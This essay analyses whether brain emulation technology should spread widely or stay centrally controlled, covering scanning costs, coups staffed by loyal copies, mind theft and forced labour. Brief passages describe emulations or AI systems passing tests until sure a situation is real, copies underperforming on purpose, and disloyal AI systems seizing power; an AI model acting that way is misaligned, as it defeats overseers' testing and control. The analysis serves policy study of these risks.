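# Spreading or Centralizing Control of Brain Emulation Technology

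## What brain emulation is and which parts of it can spread

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of running a human mind as software. A team would record the structure of one person's brain in fine detail, combine that record with a general model of how neurons work, and run the combination on computers. This software, called an emulation (or sometimes an "upload" or "em"), would reproduce the brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has emulated a human brain, or convincingly emulated even a worm's.

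If brain emulation did arrive, someone would decide who may scan people and who may copy and run the resulting emulations. One camp fears capture, in which a single party gains lasting control that others can no longer contest. It favors diffusion, in which many independent parties can do all three. The other camp fears proliferation, the spread of scans, software or hardware to parties whom nobody can supervise or force to return them. It leans towards centralized control, in which one party, or a few acting together, decides who may scan, copy and run. Robin Hanson opened the economic side of the debate with a 1994 essay, and Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg later wrote the first paper to address openness directly.

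An emulation is a file as well as a mind, so whoever holds the file can run it more than once. Each additional running instance is a copy. It starts out identical to the first and diverges as its experience differs. All the copies that descend from one scanned person make up a lineage.

### From brain to program

A scan is a record of the structure of one person's brain, and present methods destroy the brain to make it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) describes the usual procedure. Laboratory staff preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick and image each section with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. In a newer method, expansion microscopy, staff embed the tissue in a gel that swells it many times over, so that light microscopes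 can make out synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. Staff can also add fluorescent labels to the swollen tissue to identify particular proteins, most of which an electron microscope cannot tell apart.

Running an emulation from this wiring map also requires emulation software, the general model of how neurons work and change. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, splits that model into two sets of rules. The first covers how a neuron responds to its inputs over milliseconds, which biophysicists understand fairly well. The second covers how connections strengthen, weaken, form and disappear over hours and weeks, which is how learning happens. Researchers cannot yet observe these slow changes properly, because the methods that resolve a single synapse also destroy the tissue, so they can examine each sample only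 once. An emulation without the second set might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form lasting memories. If those rules were slightly wrong, the emulation might resemble the original person after years on a drug that alters mood and learning.

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish emulation from simulation, and the difference affects what a holder of the technology would actually have. A simulation only has to match a brain's outputs, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will probably invent one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

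### Where the work stands in late 2026

The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons. Biologists published its wiring in 1986 and have since mapped about ten individual animals. The best current models reproduce crawling and some simple sensing, but none covers the worm's full range of behaviour, partly because the best recordings capture only about half of its neurons, for minutes at a time. Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on the problem at MIT, concludes in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that a wiring diagram alone does not hold enough information to simulate a brain.

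Fruit flies have around 140,000 neurons, and their wiring map has proved more useful. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues used the complete map to build a model of the adult fly brain. They fitted only one parameter, the overall strength of a synapse, and then activated the model's taste and touch neurons. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, the model matched experiments on real flies in 91 percent of 164 predictions about feeding and grooming. This is a striking result for a model with one fitted parameter, but a narrow one. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2026 companion essay, the report's project lead, Max Schons, points out that most of the virtual brain was silent during the test and that the model did not fly or learn.

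The next step up may be the larval zebrafish. Researchers from Harvard, the Janelia research campus and Google recorded the activity of some 70,000 neurons in one fish while it performed tasks, then imaged its brain under an electron microscope. Schons expected the wiring map to be finished in 2026. Data that pair activity with wiring in one animal are rare, and modellers need them to learn how far structure predicts behaviour.

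The mouse brain has about 70 million neurons. Its largest dense reconstruction covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and researchers have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. The McGovern Institute's article puts a complete map 10 to 15 years away, while Schons thinks recent methods could make one possible in about five years for $100 million. Both forecasts cover only the wiring, and the gap between them reflects how unsettled the field is.

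Researchers have made even less progress on the human brain. They have imaged one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, less than a millionth of a brain, and have fully proofread 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. In 2024 a team at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, but the result was only a rough approximation of a brain. The neurons were simplified, and each had 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The team inferred the wiring from an MRI scan of one of its members, at a resolution about a million times too coarse to show a cell. The simulation ran on 14,000 graphics processors at 1/120 of real speed and covered about five minutes of biological time.

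Forecasts therefore put a human emulation decades away. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that it is likely a few decades off. Schons gives the late 2040s as an optimistic date and says he could be wrong by 20 to 50 years. More capable AI might shorten the wait. The LessWrong memo suggests that emulation would still take something like a year after artificial general intelligence arrives, because neurons take months to grow and tissue takes weeks to prepare, however good the planning. Schons doubts that gains from AI would multiply across dozens of interdependent steps.

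He also expects the first human emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to pool data from many brains to fill the gaps in each. A generic emulation would not be a copy of any particular person. In the debate about control, arguments about stolen minds, or about one person's copies crowding out everyone else's, therefore apply only to emulations that keep an individual's memories and character, which are harder to achieve.

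### Four things to hold or to share

Brain emulation technology has four parts that matter here, and a party can hold one without the others. The labels "open" and "closed" therefore mean little when applied to the technology as a whole.

| Part | Diffusion | Centralized control |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning equipment: microscopes, tissue-processing lines, tracing programs | Many independent organizations can take a brain from tissue to finished scan | One operator, or a few acting together, runs every plant that can do this or decides who may build one |
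| Emulation software | Anyone can obtain, study, alter and use a working model | An owner keeps the model secret, or lets only approved customers use it |
| Individual scans | Many parties hold scans and can pass on duplicates | One custodian, or a few acting together, holds them all and decides which to copy or run |
| Computing hardware | Many parties own, or can freely rent, enough chips to run an emulation | A few owners of data centres decide whose emulations run |

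The row on scans could describe two diffuse arrangements. A million people might each keep only their own scan, or each keep a copy of the same engineer's scan. The two have very different consequences for privacy, consent and competition for work.

Software and scans are information, so the sender keeps a copy after each transfer and cannot count on getting the shared material back. Microscopes and chips have to be manufactured, housed and powered, which makes them slower to spread and easier to find. Emulation software is also the same, or nearly the same, for everyone. According to the LessWrong memo, people differ mostly in their wiring and much less in the rules by which neurons change, so the field would pay to work out the rules roughly once. If someone published them, every later entrant would avoid that expense.

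The field's software is currently largely open. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) lists several open platforms for brain simulation, including NEST and OpenWorm. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* has publicly available datasets, code and a working cost calculator. None of these tools can emulate a person, and the research community, which has fewer than 500 people, may stop sharing its work openly once there is a product worth billions.

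Fruit fly research already shows that some parts of brain emulation can be widely available while others are not. Research groups have released maps of the fly's wiring, free simulators exist, and Schons judges that consumer gaming hardware can run a simple model of its whole brain. But few groups can produce a new map, since the most recent one of a whole female fly brain took a custom electron microscope and 33 person-years of proofreading. A hobbyist can therefore obtain a scan and the software and hardware to run it, but cannot make a new scan. If a human brain scan and its software were published in the same way, anyone could download them, but running them would take a large data centre. The owners of data centres would then decide who runs what, even under an open licence.

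### What scanning, storing and running would cost

Every price estimate for a human brain emulation is an extrapolation. The most complete set comes from the LessWrong memo. These figures need checking because the memo's author relied mainly on the 2025 report and used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, extensively for the rough calculations and the writing. Some of the figures are more reliable than others.

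Take the memo's estimate of about $4 billion for an optimized scan by expansion microscopy. Measurements in the report by Zanichelli and colleagues are enough to rebuild it:

- One laboratory imaged about 0.001 cubic millimetres of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours, finely enough to trace every neuron. A microscope that kept this up all year would cover about 1.35 cubic millimetres.
- A human brain has a volume of some 1.2 million cubic millimetres, which makes roughly 890,000 microscope-years.
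- A faster design, ExA-SPIM, records image points about 56 times as quickly. At that rate the job shrinks to about 16,000 microscope-years.
- An ExA-SPIM instrument costs $175,000 to $250,000, so 16,000 of them, running for a year, cost $2.8 billion to $4 billion.

The arithmetic is correct, but the factor of 56 is the weakest part of the estimate. ExA-SPIM has reached that speed only at a resolution far too coarse for tracing every neuron, and the estimate assumes that engineers can match the speed at a fine enough resolution. The total covers only the microscopes. The memo adds 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers for a year, and extra rounds of protein labelling would raise the cost proportionally.

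The memo estimates about $100 billion for electron microscopy, which looks low. Schons cites a 2023 study by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, that put the cost of imaging one mouse brain at $200 million to $300 million. A human brain has at least 2,400 times the volume, so at the same cost per unit of volume, imaging one would cost $480 billion to $720 billion, not including tracing the neurons. Schons estimates about $100 billion for a first human wiring map and tens of billions for each later one, but he scales up from the mouse by a factor of only 1,000 and assumes that software will do almost all the proofreading. Elsewhere in the essay, he hopes that a complete first emulation will cost tens of billions, an estimate that could easily be off by a factor of ten. The safest estimate is that a first scan would cost between several billion and several hundred billion dollars.

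Later scans would be cheaper for whoever did the first, because they would already have the microscopes. This would give the first operator a head start even if every design were public.

Developing the software would also cost money. To learn the rules that govern how neurons change, laboratories might have to grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them and measure their chemistry. The memo estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows which number of measurements is closer to what the work requires.

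Storage reverses the picture, provided that one is clear about what to store. The raw images of a human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, by the estimate of Zanichelli and colleagues, and a zettabyte is a billion terabytes. At $20 per terabyte a month, the cloud price that the memo uses, keeping them would cost $40 billion to $56 billion a month. Even the strongest compression in the report, a factor of 128, leaves a monthly bill of more than $300 million. Few parties would keep such an archive for long, and a thief could hardly carry it off. But an emulation does not need the images. It needs what the tracing programs extract from them, the wiring and the state of each synapse, and the memo puts that at 3 to 5 petabytes:

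3,000 to 5,000 terabytes × $20 = $60,000 to $100,000 a month

A mid-sized company could pay that. Each additional duplicate costs the same again, and nobody has to repeat the scan.

In the memo's central case, running the file takes 20,000 chips of the class of Nvidia's H100, a data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of fast memory. The range is 10,000 to 40,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, the central case costs $40,000 an hour. Schons also estimates 20,000 processors, with 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. His figure supports the memo's less than it appears to, because the memo builds on the report he led and because he assumes the simplest possible model of a neuron, while the memo uses a more elaborate one. The memo reaches a similar total by updating a synapse only when a signal arrives, whereas a conventional program would update every synapse ten thousand times a second. If that saving doesn't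 hold at full scale, the memo estimates that 400,000 to 1 million chips would be needed, at $800,000 to $2 million an hour.

The memo's central chip count also doesn't match its larger memory figures. Storing five petabytes on 80-gigabyte chips would take 62,500 of them, and storing three petabytes would take 37,500. The central case uses only 20,000 because it deletes the weakest synapses until the state fits into about 2 petabytes, and no one has tested whether a realistic brain model would still work after such pruning. Without pruning, the price is nearer $80,000 an hour. On the other hand, newer chips hold 288 gigabytes, so fewer would be needed. The memo also cites a 2020 estimate by Joseph Carlsmith of the computation needed to match what the brain does, as opposed to copying how it does it, and that estimate is about three orders of magnitude lower. The running cost is probably the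 price most likely to change, in either direction.

On the central figures, storing a scan for a month costs as much as running it for one and a half to two and a half hours. Running it for a week costs $6.7 million, and for a year about $350 million. Someone who inherits, buys or steals a scan therefore has a file that is cheap to keep, but they can't run it without the emulation software and the use of a very large data centre. If cloud companies rent to anyone, money is the only obstacle. If they refuse certain customers, scans can spread widely and still be runnable in very few places.

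Bradley and Saad expect emulations to take vastly more computation to develop than to deploy, and they infer that mass-produced copies could provide cheap labour. These numbers fit the first claim but not the second, at least not yet. The memo compares $40,000 an hour for an emulation with about $200 for a senior professional, a ratio of 200 to 1, which falls to 40 to 1 if the emulation can run at five times human speed. Running costs would have to halve between five and eight times before an emulation could undercut the person it came from. The supply of chips would also limit the number of copies. The memo, relying on a published forecast, puts the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2026 at the equivalent of 40 million H100s, enough to run about 2,000 emulations if the chips did nothing else.

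## The argument that wide access prevents capture

Supporters of diffusion fear a ruler who no longer needs other people. Their argument has four premises:

1. A sole holder of brain emulation technology could staff an army, a police force and an administration with copies of one loyal person.
2. Such a ruler would no longer need the cooperation of many people, and that need is what limits rulers now.
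3. Several independent holders could check one another.
4. Wide access would produce several independent holders.

If all four are true, wide access makes capture much less likely. But a reader could agree that a monopoly would be this dangerous and still doubt that wide access would prevent one.

### Copies of one loyal person

Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, described how a holder of the technology could produce trustworthy staff in large numbers. The holder saves an emulation's state, including the motives, loyalties and habits that every copy will start with. Testers give copies psychological examinations, put them in staged situations and monitor the software directly as it runs. If the copies pass, the holder can make as many more as the hardware allows. Experience would gradually change each copy's values, so the holder lets it work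 briefly, then deletes it and starts a fresh copy of the tested state.

Shulman suggests that a government could fill its army, bureaucracy and police in this way, perhaps with one copy for each resident. He calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims, and he thinks some people already hold views that would let them join one. In a 2009 survey he cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Someone who believes this may see being deleted at the end of a shift as no worse than forgetting an evening.

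A plotter would want such staff because a group of copies is less likely than a group of independent people to include someone who refuses. Suppose a coup needs a hundred officers, each with a 5 percent chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to expose it. If the officers decide independently, the chance that all of them go along is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent. A hundred copies of one officer who receive the same order in the same circumstances will nearly always decide alike, so the chance rises to almost 95 percent, and testing could raise it further. The 5 percent is only an illustration, but the difference would be large for any similar number.

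The remaining 5 percent is worse for the plotter than an ordinary refusal, because the whole force refuses at once or turns on its commander. A ruler who relies on a single lineage takes the same risk that one LessWrong commenter saw in coups carried out with AI systems, which Tom Davidson and colleagues examined in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). The commenter objected that a plotter would have to trust the AI systems, with no easy way of using humans to control them, and would therefore make it very easy for disloyal systems to seize power for themselves.

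How safely anyone could rely on an emulation depends on how well it can be tested. Testers could replay one scene thousands of times with small changes, to a subject who remembers none of the earlier runs, which no recruiter can do with ordinary officers. But an emulation that suspected a test could behave as the testers wanted until it was sure the situation was real, and an order to fire on a crowd in its home town may be hard to stage convincingly. To detect a hidden motive by watching the software, testers would have to read it from the activity of billions of simulated neurons, and present neuroscience is not close to making that possible.

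Replacing the copies also has drawbacks. A guard can start every shift from the same saved state without losing much, but a detective who has spent three months on a case cannot. For long jobs, Shulman proposes saving a new state once a copy has learned what the work requires, but each new state contains new experiences and so needs new tests. A government would also want generals, accountants and engineers, and would have to train and test a separate branch of the lineage for each. Because emulations are software, soldiers and police officers would need robotic bodies or obedient humans to act through. Offices and surveillance centres seem much easier places to start.

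### What rulers have needed other people for

Rulers depend on the cooperation of soldiers, who can refuse to shoot, and officials, who can leak or stall. Davidson and colleagues worry that AI systems could replace the people whose refusal would otherwise stop a coup. Emulated copies of a loyal person could replace them too.

The history of the worst dictatorships supports only a narrower version of this premise. Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, reviewed that history in "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). He argues that the general population hardly limited these rulers. Stalin and Mao were very secure while millions of their subjects starved, and reform came later, when conditions were comparatively good. Hitler's generals preferred a less aggressive foreign policy but did not stop him, and only military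 defeat removed the Nazis.

The Soviet and Chinese regimes softened because of succession. Nikita Khrushchev, who followed Stalin, kept the structure of the state but killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. After Mao died, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives. By 1985 the Soviet leadership struggled to find a reliable veteran of the Stalin years and appointed Mikhail Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms escalated. Caplan concludes that secret sceptics within the party are the real threat to a totalitarian regime.

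So the cooperation that mattered came from a small ruling group, and each new generation of that group had to be willing to carry on. This strengthens the capture argument, because copies of a tested brain state would supply both the cooperation and the willingness. Caplan imagined brain scans that would screen sceptics out of the party, and he thought Stalin and Mao would probably still be in power if medicine could have kept them in peak condition. An emulated ruler would not age, and emulated ministers could be reset regularly to the same opinions.

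Caplan doubts that better surveillance would make totalitarian regimes last longer, because the Soviet Union after Stalin kept the nation in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. If he is right, a ruler would not need Shulman's one copy for each resident. In a country of ten million, that would take ten million emulations, and a rough estimate is that the world's whole stock of AI chips could run only 2,000 at the end of 2026. But 2,000 incorruptible emulations, serving as officials, might be enough to fill the top posts in a government.

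Caplan had few cases, and he counts the collapse of the Soviet bloc as basically one data point. His cases also provide more evidence about keeping power than about seizing it. A plotter who has not yet replaced anyone still depends on human technicians, who hold the saved states, run the tests and could tamper with either.

### Whether several holders would restrain one another

Caplan argues that neighbouring free countries were one of the main checks on totalitarian rule. People there were visibly richer and happier, and senior party members, who were especially likely to see this first-hand, lost faith in their own system. A regime could cut off contact, as North Korea and Albania did, but then it could not borrow ideas, and in the long run it would fall so far behind that its neighbours could remove it at little risk. In a world without free countries, a regime would not face this dilemma.

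Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. His estimate is 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and 25 percent if it falls to one. He admits that these figures are guesses. The 0.1 percent is low partly by definition, since a world government could hardly emerge while the number of countries stayed the same. The 25 percent is more informative because it is his estimate of the chance that a single world government would become a lasting tyranny.

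Loyal copies would weaken the check that neighbours provide. If an official came home from abroad with doubts, the next replacement would be a loyal copy without them. Shulman expects that a holder could test teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies and build the next generation from the best performers, so a closed regime would not necessarily stagnate. The remaining check is the ability of other holders to resist by force.

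Shulman gives a reason to doubt that too. He imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction, where a first strike would destroy the victim completely and retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's inhabitants. That prospect deters people who care about their own survival. But for a superorganism that could rebuild its numbers with the spoils of war, he argues, such losses would be no worse than the everyday deletion of copies. However, Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* points out that emulations would be extremely vulnerable to a few big bombs if they all lived in a few giant cities, as Robin Hanson has proposed they might. Even a superorganism would have to be careful if an enemy could destroy all of its hardware and saved states at once.

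Holders also have to remain rivals. In George Orwell's *1984*, which Caplan discusses, three tyrannies divide the world, and their perpetual war helps keep all three in power. Governments staffed by copies might even merge, if joint inspection teams let them trust one another's promises. The argument therefore needs a stronger premise, that at least one holder is free and the free holders are strong enough to survive.

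### How long a lead lasts

Their strength depends on how late they start and how fast everyone grows. Let capacity stand for whatever decides the contest, such as the number of emulations a party can run, and suppose that it doubles every T months. A follower who starts L months after the leader, from the same size and with the same doubling time, always stays L months behind. The leader has therefore doubled L/T more times:

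leader's advantage = 2^(L/T)

| Lead | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06 | 1.12 | 1.26 | 2 |
| 3 months | 1.19 | 1.41 | 2 | 8 |
| 6 months | 1.41 | 2 | 4 | 64 |
| 12 months | 2 | 4 | 16 | 4,096 |

If capacity doubles every year, a leader with a 12-month lead has twice the capacity of each follower, so two followers who pool their capacity can match it. If capacity doubles every month, the same lead gives the leader 4,096 times the capacity of each follower. Matching it would take 4,096 followers, about twenty times the number of countries.

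More generally, N equal followers who cooperate perfectly can offset a lead of up to T × log₂(N) months. Ten of them can offset 40 months if capacity doubles yearly, but only 3.3 months if it doubles monthly. A hundred followers can offset 80 months or 6.6 months. Multiplying the number of followers by ten therefore offsets only 3.3 more doublings of the leader's capacity. Starting early matters much more. With monthly doubling, one rival who is a month behind has as much capacity as 2,048 rivals who are a year behind.

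Nick Bostrom suggested that a nation with a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology could use it to subjugate the rest of the world. Caplan finds it highly implausible that a first mover could keep its monopoly for long enough, given modern communications. How long is long enough depends on T. With yearly doubling, a leader would need ten years of secrecy to gain a factor of about 1,000, so Caplan's scepticism seems well placed. If doubling were monthly, the leader would need only ten months, and it is much less clear that a leak would come in time.

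Shulman, drawing on Hanson's work, says that economies of emulations might double every few weeks or less. That assumes copies cheap enough to replace human workers, and at $40,000 an hour they would be far too expensive. Until the price fell, capacity could grow only as fast as holders could obtain chips. This early period would be the best time to create rivals, but they could misjudge how secure their position was. If capacity doubles yearly, a follower who is a year behind has half the leader's capacity and may feel safe. If the leader then moves to monthly doubling a year before the follower does, it ends that year with 4,096 times the follower's capacity, even though its lead is still only twelve months.

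All of this assumes that followers grow at the same rate as the leader. They might grow faster, because they can imitate the leader's methods and, if someone has published the software, avoid the cost of developing it. Even then, a follower whose doubling time is a tenth shorter than the leader's would need nine times the original lead to catch up, which is nine years for a 12-month lead. Followers might also grow more slowly, for instance if the leader bought up the chips or sabotaged their data centres. If the leader doubles every month and the followers every 1.1 months, the leader's advantage grows from a factor of 4,096 to about 8,700 within a year.

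The formula also leaves out what the parties already have. A leader who began with 2,000 emulations and doubled them monthly would have about 8 million after a year. That would be a huge advantage over a follower with 2,000, but the world would still have billions of people, ordinary armies and nuclear weapons. Shulman thinks a large enough economic or technological lead could enable a leading power to disarm others. But the leader would first have to use its emulations to build weapons and factories, which would take time.

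### Access without hardware

Open access would give millions of people the legal right to run emulations, but almost none of them could afford the data centre and any new scans needed to compete with the leader. Critics of diffusion can fairly object that the right alone would not create rivals.

This is true of individuals, but some governments and the largest companies could pay. The lead-time calculation suggests that a handful of rivals is enough if they start early, so the capture argument depends much more on prompt access for a few capable parties than on access for everyone. One participant in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a LessWrong dialogue about a plan to speed up brain emulation, expected a project to scan a human brain to be an international consortium with 10 to 100 sites. If all its members received the scans and software on the same day, none would start with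 a lead over the others, but if one board kept the software to itself, the consortium would be a single holder despite its many sites.

Supporters of wider access can reply that people who are unable to compete can still obstruct a ruler. Outside researchers with the software could work out how many chips and how much electricity an emulation needs, and might then recognize a secret project from its purchases. Such a warning helps only if it comes quickly. With monthly doubling, even if rivals could start on the day they learned of the project, the leader would keep a fourfold advantage after a warning at two months and a 64-fold advantage after a warning at six.

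A country whose scientists had already worked with published software could begin its own programme without years of training, and its parliament could ask them whether to believe assurances from a holder of the technology. Closed regimes tend to be bad at checking themselves. Caplan notes that people under totalitarian rule were afraid to share bad news, and that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade.

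The possibility of leaving seems to me a weaker protection than either of these.

Caplan counts the ability to leave among the reasons for keeping many governments, since rulers treat their citizens better when they want to retain population and capital. Engineers, investors and customers could likewise abandon a holder of the technology that abused its position, if they had somewhere else to go. But a ruler who can staff everything with copies has little need to retain anybody, and an emulation cannot leave unless someone transfers its file. Exit would therefore put pressure on a holder mainly before capture.

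### If the sole holder meant well

A holder of loyal copies would not necessarily become a tyrant. Shulman points out that the copies could enforce a liberal democratic constitution, prevent the development of weapons of mass destruction or impose a permanent totalitarian state. If a sole holder were well-intentioned and stayed accountable, the capture argument would give no reason to prefer wide access. Wide access would then be justified only if its ordinary benefits, such as competition and independent research, outweighed the risks of theft and misuse.

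The good intentions would have to last, however. Caplan expects any world government to begin democratically but worries about what happens later, when no free country remains as a safety valve. If each change of leadership carried a 2 percent chance of bringing in someone who permanently abolished all limits, the chance of losing those limits within thirty changes would be 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45 percent. Saved states of officials loyal to a constitution could reduce the risk, because those officials would resist a bad successor as firmly as a tyrant's copies would resist a good one, but they would also preserve the founders' mistakes.

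Caplan warned on the blog Econlib (2008) that a world government set up to guard against other catastrophes might itself lead to totalitarianism. He concedes in his chapter that a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is really doomed without decisive action. The case for a benevolent monopoly thus depends on how dangerous proliferation is.

Accountability may be harder to arrange than good intentions, because someone outside has to be able to find out what the holder is doing and stop it. Courts have relied on police officers and soldiers to obey judgments against the government. A force of copies would do so only if the original person was more loyal to the courts than to the ruler. A legislature could insist on choosing the person to be copied, observing the tests or keeping one of the keys required to start new copies. Each of these powers would take some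 control from the holder, so an accountable sole holder would in practice share control with at least one other body.

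## Theft, misuse and computer security

Proliferation could do harm in three ways. Thieves could copy an emulated person and force the copies to work. A hostile government or armed group could gain a large skilled workforce without recruiting anybody. And findings about how brains learn could speed up the development of other AI systems, perhaps long before anyone emulates a human. No single safeguard would prevent all three. Guarding scans, for example, would protect emulated people but would not stop an AI company from learning from a paper about synapses.

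### Stolen copies

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, warned that pirates who stole a single copy of an emulation could make millions more and torture them into working in secret. One theft would be enough because every copy would already have the original's skills, such as a contract lawyer's training, and the torture would leave no direct physical evidence. Hanson expected emulations to take elaborate precautions. Some might prefer physical bodies with skulls that would self-destruct if anyone broke in, and without strong cryptography they would be wary of travelling as data. In his later book, *The Age of Em*, most emulations fear mind theft, which could also expose their secrets and cost them their investments.

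Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib (2016) that forced labour might pay. Morality and law aside, he wrote, employers' only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is that they don't know how much each worker can do. An employer could find out by starting a few dozen copies of a worker, giving them life-or-death reasons to excel and seeing what they achieved, and could then threaten every later copy with horrible pain for doing worse. The argument is less convincing for work whose quality is hard to judge. An enslaved programmer could plant a flaw that nobody notices for months, and because copies think alike, a few dozen of them might all decide to underperform without communicating.

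At present prices the pirates would also lose money, because stealing an emulation saves them its wages but not the cost of the hardware to run it. Large-scale forced labour would have to wait until computing became much cheaper or pirates could steal the computing as well.

Secrets are a more likely early target. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates a cost of $40,000 an hour. At that rate, questioning a copy of a defence minister for 24 hours would cost about $1 million, which an intelligence service could easily pay. If the copy refused to talk, the interrogators could restart it from the stolen state and try another approach.

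In *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022), the philosopher Bartlomiej Chomanski examines the vulnerability of emulated people, starting from a definition by Nicholas Vrousalis. One person is vulnerable to another if she lacks something she needs to flourish, only he can supply it, and he is free to withhold it. Chomanski treats this as a matter of degree. She becomes less vulnerable if more independent parties can supply what she needs, or if the supplier has less discretion. An emulation needs somebody's hardware to exist, and Chomanski concludes that competing institutions would probably protect emulations better than a centralized monopoly.

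That conclusion applies to an emulation who can move from one host to another. A stolen copy can't move, and nobody oversees the thief. Wider access to hardware gives an emulated person more places to go, but more people could abuse her if copies of her scan were widely held. A central custodian would not remove the danger. An intruder or a dishonest employee might take everyone's scan from the same building, and the custodian could also force copies to work.

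### A workforce for an attacker

A group that wants to build a weapon or shut down a power grid has to find skilled people, and anyone it approaches may refuse or go to the police. It could avoid most of that recruiting by stealing an emulation of one specialist. According to Scientific American, emulations might become very powerful because they may be able to think much faster than biological humans and it might be possible to copy them repeatedly. An attacker could use copies of a network engineer to probe thousands of systems at once, and faster copies would leave defenders less time to react.

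The attacker would still need the engineer's cooperation. Deceiving her might be easier than threatening her, because an emulation sees only what its captors show it. They could tell her that she was testing her own employer's defences. Getting enough hardware would be harder. A hundred copies, at 20,000 chips each, would need 2 million chips, or about 5 percent of the world's AI chips at the end of 2026. The few governments and companies that could supply so many can already hire engineers. This danger, like that of forced labour, would therefore grow mainly as computing became cheaper.

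Copies would also make it harder to establish who was behind an attack. The Observer Research Foundation (2026), an Indian think tank, warned that identical minds on many systems would complicate both accountability and attribution. If three governments held a scan of the same engineer, investigators who recognized her habits in an attack's code would learn little about which government had ordered it. The foundation adds that emulations could make decisions faster than humans in military, government and economic systems, but with weaker attribution and a greater risk of escalation. A state might feel pressure to retaliate before it knew whom to blame.

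### Knowledge that helps other AI

Researchers who want to emulate a whole brain will first produce partial results, such as a neuron model that stays accurate for hours or the rules by which connections between neurons strengthen. Critics of the field argue that AI developers would use these well before anyone completed an emulation, because they have the staff and computers to exploit a useful learning method at once. Harm could therefore begin with the first useful partial result, while supporters would get the mind they hope for, one with human values running as software, only if the project succeeded completely.

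Machine learning might make matters worse if modellers can't measure how neurons change and instead train a program to fill the gap, rewarding it whenever the simulated brain performs well. Finding some learning rule that works is easier than finding the one humans have, so the simulated brain could become steadily more capable without becoming any more human. Secrecy might not contain the findings for long, because such a project would be large and last for years, its staff would change jobs, and outsiders would gain something just from hearing that a method had worked.

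Neuroscience seems to have contributed little to AI so far. The critics reply that it has not yet advanced far enough to offer much, which is plausible but means their concern rests on a forecast rather than past evidence. The danger also depends on which technology arrives first. If artificial general intelligence comes before emulation, its developers will have built it without this help.

Publishing the rules by which neurons learn would not endanger anyone's privacy, because they don't identify anyone, but these rules are probably what an AI developer would want most. A scan of a particular engineer would be much less useful to the developer, but its release could be catastrophic for the engineer. Publishing the emulation software while keeping the scans secure would therefore protect people from theft but leak more of the knowledge that AI developers could use.

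### Why nobody can take back a release

A government that regrets exporting microscopes can stop supplying parts or seize the machines it finds. A leaked brain scan is harder to contain, because a single remaining copy is enough to spread it again, and no one can prove that they have kept none. Suppose 100 people store copies of a scan, and investigators have an independent 99 percent chance of finding and deleting each one. The chance that they delete them all is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. With 1,000 copies, it is about 0.004 percent.

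Encryption helps only while the key stays secret. Once someone has decrypted a scan and saved the result, the owner can't lock it again by changing the key. The person scanned can't replace what leaked as she would a password, because she can't change her childhood or the way she responds to threats. A stolen scan goes out of date as its secrets expire and its professional knowledge ages, but this protects her employer more than it protects the copies run from the scan.

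This is a reason to delay publishing the software, since a holder can publish it later but can't withdraw it afterward, just as nobody can recall an AI model that people have already downloaded. Waiting might be worthwhile if researchers expected to learn soon whether they could make computers secure. But a leader's capture of control may also be permanent. If a leader's capacity doubled monthly, rivals who waited a year for better evidence would start too far behind to restrain it. Delay carries little risk only while emulations remain too expensive for a leader to multiply quickly.

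### Counting the holders

Critics of diffusion can put their case as a simple calculation. Suppose each holder of the technology has a probability p of misusing it catastrophically in any year, and that the holders act independently. With N holders, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 0.1 percent, the results are as follows.

| Holders | Chance within one year | Chance within ten years |
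|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 99.995% |

Even if the risk of an incident looks negligible for one holder, at least one incident is nearly certain when a thousand holders each run that risk for ten years. But the probability of an incident is an assumption, and so is everything else about the holders.

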